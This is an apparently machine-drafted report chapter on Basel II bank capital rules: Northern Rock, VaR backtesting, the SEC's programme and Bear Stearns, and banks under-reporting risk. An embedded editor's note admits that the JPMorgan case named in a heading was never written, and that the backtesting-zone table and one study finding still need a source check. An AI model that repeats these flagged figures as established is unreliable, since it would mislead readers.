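*QIS5 results show US right to worry*, an article on Risk.net, contrasts the 12.5% fall in the American study with a 7.1% fall for large banks on the advanced approach in the international one. The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the international study included the 1.06 scaling factor and because the 7.1% includes some American data. For large banks outside the United States on either version of the IRB approach, the fall was only 4.5%, so American banks seem to have stood to gain more.

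The Basel Committee had added the scaling factor to prevent such a fall, but on a simple calculation the factor would have had to rise from 1.06 to at least 1.14 to restore the large banks' old requirement. In May 2006 the Committee announced that it would keep the factor at 1.06. It reasoned that good economic conditions had lowered the results by an amount nobody could measure precisely, that the data were still uncertain, and that supervisors would make sure banks kept enough capital throughout the cycle. Each point was defensible, but if good times had lowered the estimates in 2005, they would do so again in every later boom, and the Committee was now relying on national supervisors to correct for it.

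### Delay, the leverage ratio and the temporary floors

American regulators reacted more strongly. In April 2005 the four agencies delayed publishing their Basel II proposal, which CFO reported had been due that summer, to study the results. The FDIC told the Senate in November that all the agencies had found the results unacceptable, citing the size of the reductions and the large differences in capital for what seemed to be identical risks. The agencies had already announced a new plan on 30 September. *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks 2006), a briefing for Congress, notes that the European Union was already putting Basel II into effect while the Americans were still revising their version.

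The plan moved the first year of parallel calculations to 2008 and limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall in each of the three years after that. It also kept the American leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Most other Basel Committee members had no such rule. The American minimum was Tier 1 capital equal to 4% of total assets for most banks and 3% for the strongest.

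The leverage ratio would have mattered a great deal to a mortgage lender. At the average risk weight in QIS-4, a bank needed 1.73 in capital for every 100 of mortgages. Under the leverage ratio it needed 3 or 4, regardless of its models' estimates. The agencies observed that with requirements as low as those in the study, the leverage ratio could become a tighter constraint than it had been. Large banks disliked it for this reason. Its drawback is that it gives a bank no credit for holding safe assets, but a bank cannot satisfy it by changing an estimate.

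The Basel Committee's own safeguard was a set of transitional floors. A bank moving to the IRB approach had to hold capital of at least 95% of its Basel I requirement in 2007, 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009. Banks on the advanced version for company loans started a year later, at 90%. The American plan had floors of 95%, 90% and 85%, starting in 2009.

The small bank from the first section, for example, needed capital of 4.96 under Basel I, and its approved models would have cut this to 4.

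| Year | Floor | Capital the bank must have |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 95% of 4.96 | 4.71 |
| 2008 | 90% of 4.96 | 4.46 |
| 2009 | 80% of 4.96 = 3.97 | 4.00 (the models' figure, now above the floor) |

Both impact studies left out the floors, so their figures show the eventual change in requirements rather than banks' immediate gain. The floors were supposed to end after 2009, but in July of that year the Committee decided to keep them. Basel III later replaced them with a permanent floor of a different design.

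### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a building society, a savings institution owned by its members, until it became a bank in 1997. By 2007 it was the fifth-largest mortgage bank in Britain. The European Commission later put its total assets on 30 June 2007 at £113.5 billion, in a decision on state aid. The bank had grown much faster than its deposits, and raised the rest of its funding in financial markets. At the end of 2006, about 40% of its funding came from selling bonds backed by its mortgages and another 24% from wholesale borrowing, meaning loans from banks and professional investors that usually need renewing within months.

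The bank had applied to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, for the waiver from the standard rules that British banks needed to use their own models. MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings* quotes the chief executive, Adam Applegarth, saying that with the waiver "the next stage of our strategic development can start". The FSA told the bank on 29 June 2007 that it had approved the application.

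The effect on paper was large. In its half-year results, Northern Rock reported that its risk-weighted assets were about £19 billion under Basel II, compared with about £34 billion under Basel I. The weight on its home mortgages had dropped from 50% to about 15%. At 8%, that meant a minimum of roughly £1.5 billion instead of £2.7 billion, or 1.3% of total assets instead of 2.4%. (Even the Basel I figure was low, partly because mortgages that the bank had turned into bonds mostly dropped out of the calculation.)

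Those results came out on 25 July, less than four weeks after the approval. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* (2007) reported the higher dividend, a plan to buy back shares and a warning that rising interest rates would hold back profits. The bank said Basel II allowed it to pay more. Applegarth later told members of parliament that the change in risk weights had left the bank with surplus capital.

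Most of that surplus wasn't available yet. Under the 95% floor, the bank's requirement in 2007 could fall only from about £2.7 billion to about £2.6 billion, and even in 2009 it could have fallen no lower than about £2.2 billion. The directors were committing themselves to higher payments based on capital relief that would mostly come in later years.

In August 2007, investors worried about American mortgages stopped buying mortgage bonds of almost every kind, and lenders to banks cut back. Northern Rock could no longer replace its borrowing as it fell due, so it turned to the Bank of England for emergency support. News of this got out on the evening of 13 September, and the next morning depositors were queuing outside the branches. The queues ended after the government guaranteed deposits on 17 September. Northern Rock still planned to pay a dividend totalling £60 million on 26 October.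 Property Week reported objections from MPs who thought this sent "the wrong message" to taxpayers, and the bank then dropped the payment. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's Fifth Report, *The run on the Rock* (2008), put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on wholesale funding. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. On the dividend, it criticised the FSA for letting the bank weaken its balance sheet when the FSA was itself worried about liquidity, the ability of banks to find cash when they need it.

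Northern Rock ran out of funding; its models did not cause the run. The Bank of England ended up lending it more than £20 billion. The £60 million dividend, including an increase of about £14 million, was tiny by comparison, and the bank never paid it. Basel II does not explain the bank's size either, because Northern Rock had built its whole business under Basel I. It grew from £101 billion at the end of 2006 to £113.5 billion on 30 June 2007, and the approval came only on 29 June. More capital might have made lenders a little more willing, but in August 2007 they were refusing much stronger banks as well.

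The run doesn't show whether the models misjudged the mortgages, because depositors and investors were reacting to the funding problem and had little information about defaults. Later results are somewhat more informative. In 2008 the nationalised bank set aside about £0.9 billion for bad loans and lost about £1.4 billion before tax, close to the £1.5 billion minimum that its models had produced. That looks bad for a requirement meant to cover a once-in-a-thousand-years loss. However, part of the loss had nothing to do with defaults, and some of the bad loans were unsecured. The new management was also encouraging customers to take their mortgages elsewhere, and the safest borrowers were the ones who could.

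Northern Rock's records were also a problem. In April 2010 the FSA fined the bank's former deputy chief executive and its former credit director for not disclosing how bad its problem loans were before the run (East & Partners, *Northern Rock executives fined A$1.1m*, 2010). The case was about the arrears figures the bank reported, not its capital model, so it does not prove that the model used false data. But a bank bases its PD estimates on its own count of borrowers who stop paying, and the supervisor was relying on a bank whose managers had understated that kind of number.

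The case shows that a supervisor's approval could be worth money to shareholders almost immediately. It also shows a supervisor concentrating on the wrong danger. The FSA had examined the bank's credit models in detail and approved them eleven weeks before the run. Mayes suggests in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that the work of adopting Basel II may have drawn attention away from more basic principles, and notes that bank regulation had concentrated on capital for twenty years. This is plausible, though nobody can know what the FSA's staff would have done with the time. In its own review, which Mondo Visione carried in March 2008, the FSA admitted weaknesses in how it had supervised the bank, but its board stood by its general approach, in which a bank's directors and managers have the main responsibility for running it soundly.

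### Did Basel II cause the crisis?

Many accounts of the crisis give Basel II a leading role that the dates don't support. In these accounts, banks got to set their own capital requirements, so they cut their capital and then failed when losses came. The criticism behind this is serious. *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008), a paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia's annual conference, remarks that the advanced approach "comes close to letting banks set their own Pillar 1 capital".

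The American banks, which were closest to the bad mortgages, were under Basel I throughout, and European banks had used loan models for only a few months by August 2007. The floor also meant that a bank whose models halved its risk-weighted assets could reduce its requirement by only 5% that year. So banks' fragility in the summer of 2007 didn't come from capital that Basel II loan models had already released.

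Capital had been shrinking relative to total assets for a long time. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England later charted the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets at a group of large international banks. It fell fairly steadily from about 70% in 1993 to below 40% by 2011. The 8% minimum equals 5.6% of total assets when the ratio is 70%, and 3.2% when it is 40%. The International Monetary Fund reported in April 2008 that ten of the largest American and European banks had roughly doubled their assets in five years, to about €15 trillion, while their risk-weighted assets had grown much more slowly, to about €5 trillion.

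Basel I applied for most of the period before 2008, so banks achieved this decline largely without loan models. They moved into assets with low risk weights, such as loans to other banks, short-term loans secured on bonds, and assets held for trading. From 2002, American rules also gave a 20% weight to top-rated bonds backed by private mortgages. A bank that sold $100 of mortgages and bought $100 of these bonds cut its capital requirement from $4 to $1.60, but if similar mortgages backed the bonds, it was still exposed to the same housing market. Accounting explains part of the decline. From 2005, new international standards made many European banks report derivatives at much larger amounts, which raised their total assets without adding comparable risk. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much banks gamed the rules, although its fall is hard to explain by accounting alone.

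*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), by Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, studies conduits, legally separate companies that banks set up to buy mortgages, bonds and other assets. A conduit paid for these by issuing commercial paper, a form of debt that investors have to renew every few weeks or months. The bank that set up the conduit promised to provide funding if investors stopped renewing. By the summer of 2007, conduits held about $1.3 trillion in assets.

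The advantage came from the lower capital requirement Basel I set for the promise. A bank needed 8 of capital for every 100 of ordinary loans it held itself, but in most countries it needed none if a conduit held the loans and the bank guaranteed to provide cash for less than a year. In the United States it needed 0.8 after regulators tightened the rule in 2004. Legally the bank promised liquidity, not protection against losses, but the terms usually required it to pay investors out before the assets defaulted. When investors fled in August 2007, nearly all of them got their money back, and the banks took the losses. Acharya and his colleagues also found that banks with less capital used these guarantees more, and that the shares of banks with larger conduits fell further when the run began. Spanish and Portuguese banks, whose supervisors required the same capital for guaranteed conduit assets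 as for assets on the balance sheet, sponsored hardly any conduits.

This is better evidence than the story about Basel II, because the rule was in force and we know which banks used it and what losses followed. In one respect it also reverses the usual conclusion, since Basel II's standardised approach would have required up to 1.6 for the same short-term guarantee, and adopting it sooner would have made conduits slightly more expensive. But conduits don't explain the fall in Haldane's ratio, because the assets banks kept off their books were missing from both total and risk-weighted assets. They don't explain the whole crisis either, since much of it happened at mortgage companies, insurers and investment banks that had no reason to care about this rule.

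A stronger version of the claim is that banks acted in anticipation of the new rules. They knew from 2004 that mortgages would soon need far less capital, and a bank might sensibly have expanded its mortgage business early and held the loans in a conduit or a securitisation until the new risk weights arrived. Northern Rock's directors certainly planned around future capital relief. But the existing rules already made it profitable to keep loans off the balance sheet, and American regulators had signalled by 2005 that they would limit the reductions, just as the riskiest American lending was speeding up. Anticipation may have contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

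The timing rules out only the loan models as a cause of the crisis. Banks had been using models to set capital for their trading desks since the end of 1997, and by 2007 those desks held many of the mortgage bonds that went bad.

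## Trading-desk models: the SEC's programme, the losses of 2007–08 and JPMorgan's 2012 model change

A trading desk buys bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to sell them again, often within days. The bank revalues these holdings daily at market prices, which gives it about 250 results a year to check its model against. Errors in the model should therefore show up within months, whereas errors in a loan model may take years because defaults are rare. This made trading desks a sensible place to start if regulators were going to trust banks' models at all.

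### Value-at-risk and the 1996 rule

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed fixed capital charges for trading positions. Banks asked to use their existing in-house models, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed a version that allowed this. It issued the final rule in January 1996. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) calls the reliance on such models "a significant innovation in supervisory methods".

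The models estimate value-at-risk (VaR). If a desk has a one-day VaR of 10 million at the 99% level, the model predicts a loss of more than 10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR doesn't measure how much larger those losses could be. One common way to calculate it is to take the desk's present holdings, work out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, and rank the results. The third-worst loss is roughly the 99% VaR. Some banks instead estimate how much prices vary and how closely they move together, and then assume that the results follow a bell curve. Both methods rely on past prices to estimate how bad a bad day would be.

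The 1996 rule required banks to calculate VaR at the 99% level, using a price shock equivalent to ten trading days and at least one year of price history. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the past sixty business days.

Banks could turn a one-day VaR into a ten-day one by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, although for options the Committee allowed this only for a limited time. The shortcut is accurate if each day's price change is independent of the day before. It gives too low a figure when prices fall day after day because everybody is trying to sell.

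Here is the calculation for a desk whose one-day VaR averaged 10 million over the past sixty days and was 12 million yesterday:

| Step | Millions |
|---|---|
| Average ten-day VaR (10 × 3.16) | 31.6 |
| Three times the average | 94.9 |
| Yesterday's ten-day VaR (12 × 3.16) | 37.9 |
| Capital charge (the higher of the last two) | 94.9 |
| Amount added to risk-weighted assets (× 12.5) | 1,186 |

Yesterday's VaR sets the charge only when it is more than three times the recent average, which takes an extraordinary shock. Otherwise the charge depends on the average, which moves slowly. If this desk's VaR doubled overnight and stayed there, the charge would be only a third higher after twenty trading days and would take sixty to double.

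Banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basle Committee replied by listing the models' weaknesses. Extreme price moves happen more often than a bell curve implies, and the past can be a poor guide because volatility and correlations sometimes change abruptly. The models mostly ignored trading within the day, used simplified methods to value complicated instruments and could not capture exceptional events. Nearly all of these problems appeared in 2007 and 2008. The Committee judged three to be "appropriate and reasonable" given the other settings, but did not derive it from these weaknesses, and nobody could say how large a multiplier would make up for a risk that the model had left out.

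### Calm prices and missing risks

Multiplying the VaR by three adds little capital if the VaR is close to zero. Suppose a desk owns bonds worth 1 billion, and on the third-worst day of the past year they lost 0.05% of their value. The one-day VaR is 0.5 million and the capital charge is 4.7 million, less than 0.5% of the bonds' value. Under Basel I, ordinary company loans of the same amount would have required 80 million. The lower charge may be right for a safe bond, but the calculation produces the same charge for a bond that pays reliably until house prices fall and then loses a fifth of its value.

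The Committee warned in its overview that a short price history could produce a very low VaR if it coincided with an unusually stable period. It had asked for comments on a dual observation period, with a short history and a long one, but concluded that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Banks could therefore go on using a single year. A longer history, however, makes VaR slower to react when markets become more dangerous.

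The Committee was more cautious about specific risk, the risk that one issuer's bond falls when the general market doesn't. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured this risk for bonds, and the models generally left out defaults and other sudden events. A bank that modelled specific risk still had to hold at least half of the standardised charge for it, or the full charge if its model took little account of it. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, required a bank to apply the equivalent of a multiplier of four to its modelled specific risk until it could show that its model captured defaults and similar events.

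The banks got most of what they wanted on correlations. The 1995 draft required a bank to calculate separate VaRs for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities and add them up. The final rule let a bank assume that gains in one market would offset losses in another, if the supervisor was satisfied with the bank's system for measuring correlations. For a bank with a VaR of 8 million on interest rates and 6 million on shares, the draft gave a total of 14 million. If gains and losses in the two markets are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, the final rule gives 10 million, or 29% less. If the markets fall together in a crisis, 14 million is closer to the bank's actual risk.

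In December 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) published a comparison of the capital charges produced by banks' own models and by the standardised approach, using the actual portfolios of several major banks. The models generally produced a lower charge. The Committee regarded this as proper credit for diversification and a reward for building good models, and it kept the multiplier at three.

### Counting the bad days

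The rule also had an automatic check. Every bank had to compare its one-day VaR with what the desk actually made or lost, and count the days in the past 250 on which the loss was larger. These days are called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three. The Committee sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and raised the multiplier for banks with too many:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Charge for the desk above (millions) |
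|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 94.9 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 107.5 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 110.7 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 115.4 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 118.6 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 121.7 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 126.5 |

Comparing daily results with VaR is a far better test than anything available for loans. If daily results follow a bell curve and a bank reports half its true VaR, it should have about 31 exceptions in a year, which a supervisor would almost certainly notice. Five years of loan defaults might not reveal an error that large. Smaller errors are harder to detect. A bank whose VaR is 12% too low has about five exceptions in an average year, but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone through bad luck.

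The penalties are less convincing than the test, because the maximum multiplier is only a third higher than the minimum. A bank that reports less than three quarters of its true VaR therefore faces a lower capital charge than if it had reported accurately, even after the full penalty. If the desk in the example reported half its VaR and landed in the red zone, its charge would be 63.2 million instead of 94.9 million. To deter this, the supervisor has to be willing to reject the model, which is a much bigger step than applying a multiplier from a table.

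The count also ignores the size of the losses. If a desk has a VaR of 10 million, a loss of 11 million and a loss of 500 million each count as one exception. A desk holding bonds that rarely move but occasionally collapse can pass the test every year until they do, and then suffer ruinous losses that count as very few exceptions.

### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

The large Wall Street firms Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley were outside the Basel system because they weren't commercial banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised their American broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities for customers and for the firm, but no American regulator supervised the groups as a whole. This became a problem when the European Union decided that foreign financial groups without such supervision could face significant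 restrictions on their European business.

In June 2004 the SEC responded with a voluntary arrangement, the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. A firm that joined let the SEC supervise the whole group, including the parent company and its previously unregulated subsidiaries. In return, the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* allowed the firm's broker-dealer to calculate its capital using mathematical models. Citigroup and JPMorgan also got permission to use the models, but the Federal Reserve already supervised them as groups.

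The firms benefited from a change to a different kind of capital rule. A broker-dealer has to keep enough net capital to pay its customers promptly if it gets into trouble. Net capital is roughly what the firm is worth, minus a deduction, called a haircut, for each security in case its price falls before the firm can sell it. The SEC had always set the haircuts itself, but from 2004 an approved firm could replace many of them with the output of its own models.

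Kwak (2012), in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, quotes the SEC's estimate that firms' haircut deductions would fall by about 40% on average. For example, a broker-dealer worth $10 billion with haircuts of $5 billion has net capital of $5 billion. If the models cut the haircuts by 40%, to $3 billion, its net capital rises to $7 billion although its assets haven't changed. The parent company could then move the surplus to another part of the group. The SEC listed this among the benefits of the rule and estimated that the capital would earn about 0.2 percentage points more in its new use.

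The programme relaxed some requirements, but the parent companies also took on new obligations. Each had to calculate a capital ratio by the Basel method and keep it at 10% or more, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank holding company well capitalised. Each also had to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. A broker-dealer using the models needed at least $500 million of net capital and had to warn the SEC if its capital before haircuts fell below $5 billion.

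The SEC had only about thirteen staff to monitor the firms, in teams of three per firm, and another seven to carry out inspections. The parent companies could leave the programme whenever they liked.

### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and the most dependent on mortgages. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Lenders refused to renew even loans backed by high-quality securities. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money through JPMorgan on Friday 14 March, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm.

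Bear Stearns met every capital requirement of the SEC's programme until it collapsed, according to its own figures, which the inspectors who later examined the case did not recalculate. The rules also required it to hold $5 billion in cash and saleable assets. It had $21 billion in early March 2008, up from $7.6 billion the previous May.

A senator asked the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, to find out how the supervision had worked. With help from Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, Kotz published his findings that September in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2008). The report's main conclusion about capital is that a firm can meet the requirement and still be too weak to borrow. By March 2008, Bear Stearns's ten-year bonds yielded 4.6 percentage points more than American government bonds, so investors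 clearly doubted that the firm was safe. Its total assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, which is about $3 of equity for every $100 of assets. A firm with that little equity can report a capital ratio of 10% only if its risk-weighted assets are around $30 for every $100 of total assets, or if it counts much besides equity as capital.

Bear Stearns's VaR model left out the risk that mattered most. The firm held many securities that were based on loans to borrowers with good or nearly good credit and were not backed by government-linked agencies. Investors normally accept a slightly higher interest rate on these securities than on safer bonds, but when they get nervous they demand a much higher one, and the price falls. The model did not cover that risk. When the firm joined the SEC's programme in November 2005, its models also did not seem to include house prices, borrowers'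 credit scores or the share of borrowers behind on their payments.

Bear Stearns and the SEC both knew that something was missing. In 2005 the firm gave the SEC a list of proposed stress tests, which estimate losses in a particular bad event. Most of them concerned mortgages. Kyle found no documents showing that anybody ran these tests or discussed them with the SEC until 2007. He also found no discussion of the worst case, in which house prices fall, borrowers default and nobody will buy the securities. Late in 2007 the firm added house prices to its mortgage models. By then it owned large amounts of mortgage securities that it could not easily sell, so the better model mostly helped it find ways to hedge them.

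The people checking the models were in a weak position. In 2006, the firm's risk managers specialised in exotic derivatives, although its business was increasingly in mortgages. The staff who built the models sat with the staff who validated them and the traders who used them. Kyle thought this might help them communicate but made the checkers less independent, in fact and in appearance. Key risk managers left at bad moments. A review of the mortgage models should have been finished before the subprime crisis broke out in February 2007, but it was still going on when the firm collapsed thirteen months later.

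The traders also used their own models, so the VaR that the SEC saw described a different risk from the one they thought they were taking. Kyle concluded that Bear Stearns used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its risk. Basel II's use test was meant to prevent this for loans. If a firm reports one set of numbers to the regulator and uses another for its own decisions, the reported numbers can be wrong for years without costing the traders money.

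SEC staff had spotted many of these problems. They knew before Bear Stearns joined the programme that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its internal limits. In 2006 they discussed problems at one of its subsidiaries that, in Kyle's view, were precisely the kind that grew into the subprime crisis. But they did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings, raise more capital or add a collapse of the subprime market to its stress tests. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished examining them, which makes it harder for a supervisor to require fixes as a condition of approval.

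### Capital that depends on prices

The SEC Office of Inspector General also describes a problem separate from VaR. A trading desk's capital depends on how the firm values its securities, and in a crisis there may be no reliable price. Suppose a security is on the books at 100, could be sold for 80 and carries a capital requirement of 5. Selling it would reduce the firm's capital by 20 but its requirement by only 5, so the firm looks healthier if it keeps the security and delays recognising the loss. Low capital requirements make this worse, because selling then frees up less capital. When many firms keep such securities for the same reason, there is little trading and prices become even harder to establish.

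When two banks value the same contract differently, their combined capital can be overstated. If one records a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 6, together they report 4 of capital that doesn't exist. Disputes over valuations became more common in the summer of 2007. The SEC's staff considered them unavoidable and said that the amounts in dispute at Bear Stearns were much smaller than elsewhere.

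Bear Stearns's loans to its own hedge funds were more serious. In June 2007 it lent heavily to one of the two failing funds, taking as collateral the fund's mortgage securities. The fund had little else to repay the loan with. If the securities rose in value, the fund's investors might benefit, but if they fell, Bear Stearns would take the loss. Kyle argued that the firm therefore needed at least as much capital as if it had bought the securities outright, and his reading of the SEC's files suggested that it may have set aside less. The capital rules treated a loan to a fund differently from a purchase of the fund's assets, even though the firm was exposed to the same fall in prices.

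None of this proves that bad models brought Bear Stearns down. The inspector general said he had not tried to establish the cause of the collapse. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that a well-capitalised firm had suffered a crisis of confidence, and the SEC's staff added that the whole industry had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. This defence has some merit, because the most damaging assumption, that a firm could always borrow against good collateral, was in the SEC's own liquidity rule. Bear Stearns's model was better than the regulator's on this point, since the firm had stopped relying on that assumption by November 2006, when it began planning around a crisis lasting sixty days.

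But confidence and capital are hard to separate. Lenders were refusing to renew their loans because they doubted that the firm could absorb its mortgage losses, and they couldn't check its valuations. A firm with twice the equity might have kept some of them. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who had helped write the old capital rule, blamed inadequate net capital and a lack of limits on debt, and dismissed rumours as the cause.

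Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the inspector general's report. The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) quotes him as saying that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms could leave at their discretion. By then the programme had no firms left to supervise, since Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover by Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Broker-dealers with SEC approval could still use the models to compute their capital after the programme ended, as JD Supra's *The SEC Adopts Security-Based Swap Regulations Governing Capital, Margin and Collateral Segregation* notes in describing later rules.

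### Did the rule let leverage rise?

The best-known story about the SEC's programme is that it abolished a limit on borrowing. In this account, Wall Street firms could borrow only 12 times their capital until the SEC removed the cap in 2004, and they then borrowed 33 times their capital, which left them unable to withstand the fall in prices. Pickard started the story with an article in American Banker in August 2008, and the New York Times ran a similar account on its front page that October. The economists Alan Blinder, Joseph Stiglitz, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff were among those who repeated it.

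In a review of twenty-one books about the crisis, Andrew Lo (2012), a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the story as an example of how a plausible mistake spreads. His first point is that the two numbers measure different things. The 12 was an early-warning level in a rule that capped a broker-dealer's unsecured debt at 15 times its net capital. The 33 is the total assets of the whole Bear Stearns group divided by its equity. Large broker-dealers instead followed an alternative test that required net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them, and under it their ratios of assets to equity had long been far above 15. The SEC did not change either test in 2004.

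His second point is that the 2004 rule can't explain the firms' leverage, because it had been just as high six years earlier. He cites figures from *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of four firms that later joined the programme, three had assets of at least 28 times their equity at the end of 1998, a higher ratio than at the end of 2006. Bear Stearns was also above 28 in 1998.

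Kwak, a co-author of one of the books Lo reviewed, accepts that the limit stayed the same but thinks Lo is too easy on the SEC. The SEC did not change how much capital the firms needed, but it let them use a more generous calculation of how much they had. Kwak points out that leverage rose at every one of these firms after 2004. He is not reassured that it returned to its 1998 level, because the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management that year frightened regulators around the world.

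The two accounts are compatible. The popular story is wrong about what the SEC changed, and the jump it cites from 12 to 33 compares two unrelated ratios. But the models did lower the haircuts, as the SEC had said they would, and a parent company could use the capital this released to expand elsewhere. Neither Lo nor Kwak has figures showing how much capital each firm released or where it went. Kwak guesses that the effect on leverage was perhaps not that large. Timing also limited the effect, since Bear Stearns did not get its approval until November 2005.

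The inspector general's complaint is easier to defend than either version of the leverage story. The programme let the firms rely on models without adding a simple limit on total assets as a backstop. American commercial banks were already subject to such a limit, the leverage ratio.

### Do banks report too little trading risk?

Bear Stearns is only one firm, and its VaR could have been wrong by accident. Researchers can test more broadly for deliberate understatement by counting exceptions, the times when a bank's loss exceeds its reported VaR. If banks understate risk to save capital, they should have more exceptions when capital is most valuable to them.

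A 2017 study by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that banks under-reported their trading risk more when they were short of capital. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) draws on two of their other results. Banks with larger trading businesses at the start of 2006 under-reported more between then and 2013. Banks also seemed to under-report strategically near the number of exceptions at which penalties begin, but not where penalties were already high. This suggests intent more strongly than a high number of exceptions alone, because an honest modelling mistake has no obvious reason to depend on how close the bank is to a penalty.

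Elizaveta Sizova, an economist at the Norwegian School of Economics, asks whether the penalties are large enough to make banks report honestly. In her model, a bank knows its chance of a bad outcome and the regulator doesn't. Understating that chance saves capital for certain, while the bank is penalised only if the bad outcome happens. A bank that cares only about its average result has no reason to lie if the extra penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least as large as the capital saved. If lying saves 1 unit of capital and the bad outcome has a 5% probability, the extra penalty must be at least 20 units. Smaller penalties can work for banks that dislike uncertainty enough.

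She then examined whether real banks behave as though they were nervous, using data on 17 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019. She read their disclosures for changes to their VaR models and, where she could, classified each change by whether it would raise or lower the capital requirement. If the penalties worked, a bank with many exceptions should switch to a more demanding model. She found instead that the more a bank had under-reported in the past, the less likely it was to report such a switch.

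American regulators changed their rules for trading risk in 2013 to capture it better. Sizova finds that under-reporting at American banks then rose by 50%, while the risk they reported fell by 35%, and by more at banks with larger trading businesses. The banks' models seem to have become too optimistic. Many banks were trading less, which could explain the lower VaR, but cutting positions reduces losses along with VaR and so should not lead to more exceptions.

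This evidence is limited because the sample has only seventeen banks, the banks supplied the data themselves, and the paper is still a working paper. Exceptions also cluster for innocent reasons. When a calm year ends suddenly, the VaR of every bank using a year of price history is too low, and all of them record exceptions in the same few weeks. Sizova uses statistical methods meant to separate such shocks from the banks' own choices, but no method can fully establish a risk manager's intentions.

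Banks can also have reasons to overstate VaR. Exceptions are embarrassing and invite questions from the supervisor, while a slightly high VaR requires only a little more capital, so a cautious bank might well prefer it. Sizova's results suggest that many banks were less cautious than regulators assumed when they set the penalties, and that better supervision can reduce the problem. Many banks publish their count of exceptions, and reading it takes no special skill. Acting on it means telling a large bank that it can no longer use its model, and the 1996 rule left that decision to each supervisor.

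<!-- Note for the editor: UBS's 2008 report, Basel 2.5, the trading-book review, the JPMorgan case (still named in the heading), Berkowitz and O'Brien, and Pérignon, Deng and Wang are missing because the research notes supply no pages on them and say not to write them from memory. The backtesting-zone table and the first sentence on Begley and colleagues' finding also need a source check. -->

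## German loan records: did banks understate the risk of their loans?

Supervisors have no daily count of exceptions for loans, so a low default estimate can go unnoticed for years. As in Sizova's model of trading desks, a bank gains on average from a low estimate if:

```
saving in capital cost > chance of detection × penalty
```

If the bank reports a PD of 0.5% for the book of 200 company loans worth 100 million when the true figure is 1%, its capital requirement falls by 1.82 million. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits, it saves about 0.15 million a year, or 0.73 million over five years. A supervisor who looks only at the number of defaults has a 54% chance of catching the error in that time, so the penalty must be at least 1.35 million to make the low estimate unprofitable.

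For very safe borrowers, the bank saves less by understating risk, but the penalty needed to deter it is larger. Reporting 0.05% instead of 0.1% saves the bank only 0.32 million over five years. But the supervisor has only an 8% chance of noticing, so the penalty has to be at least 4 million. Both calculations assume that defaults are independent, so they overstate the supervisor's chance of noticing.

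The 1996 rule gave supervisors a table of automatic penalties for trading desks, but Basel II had no such table for loans. A supervisor could make a bank correct its model, but that would only end the saving, and the bank would keep what it had already gained.

### Fines, audits and leverage limits

A supervisor also cannot collect a fine from a bank that has lost all its capital. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, examines what happens when supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. A leverage ratio makes a bank's owners put up more money regardless of the risk its model estimates. The owners then bear more of any loss, so they gain less from taking hidden risks, and a bank that gets through a bad year has more capital left to pay a fine. Blum concludes that supervisors may need a leverage ratio to get truthful reports.

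Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, disagrees about the leverage ratio. In his model, as in Blum's, only the bank knows its risk. The regulator can get honest reports by fining any bank whose losses would be very unlikely if its reported model were right, which is roughly the aim of the trading-desk rule.

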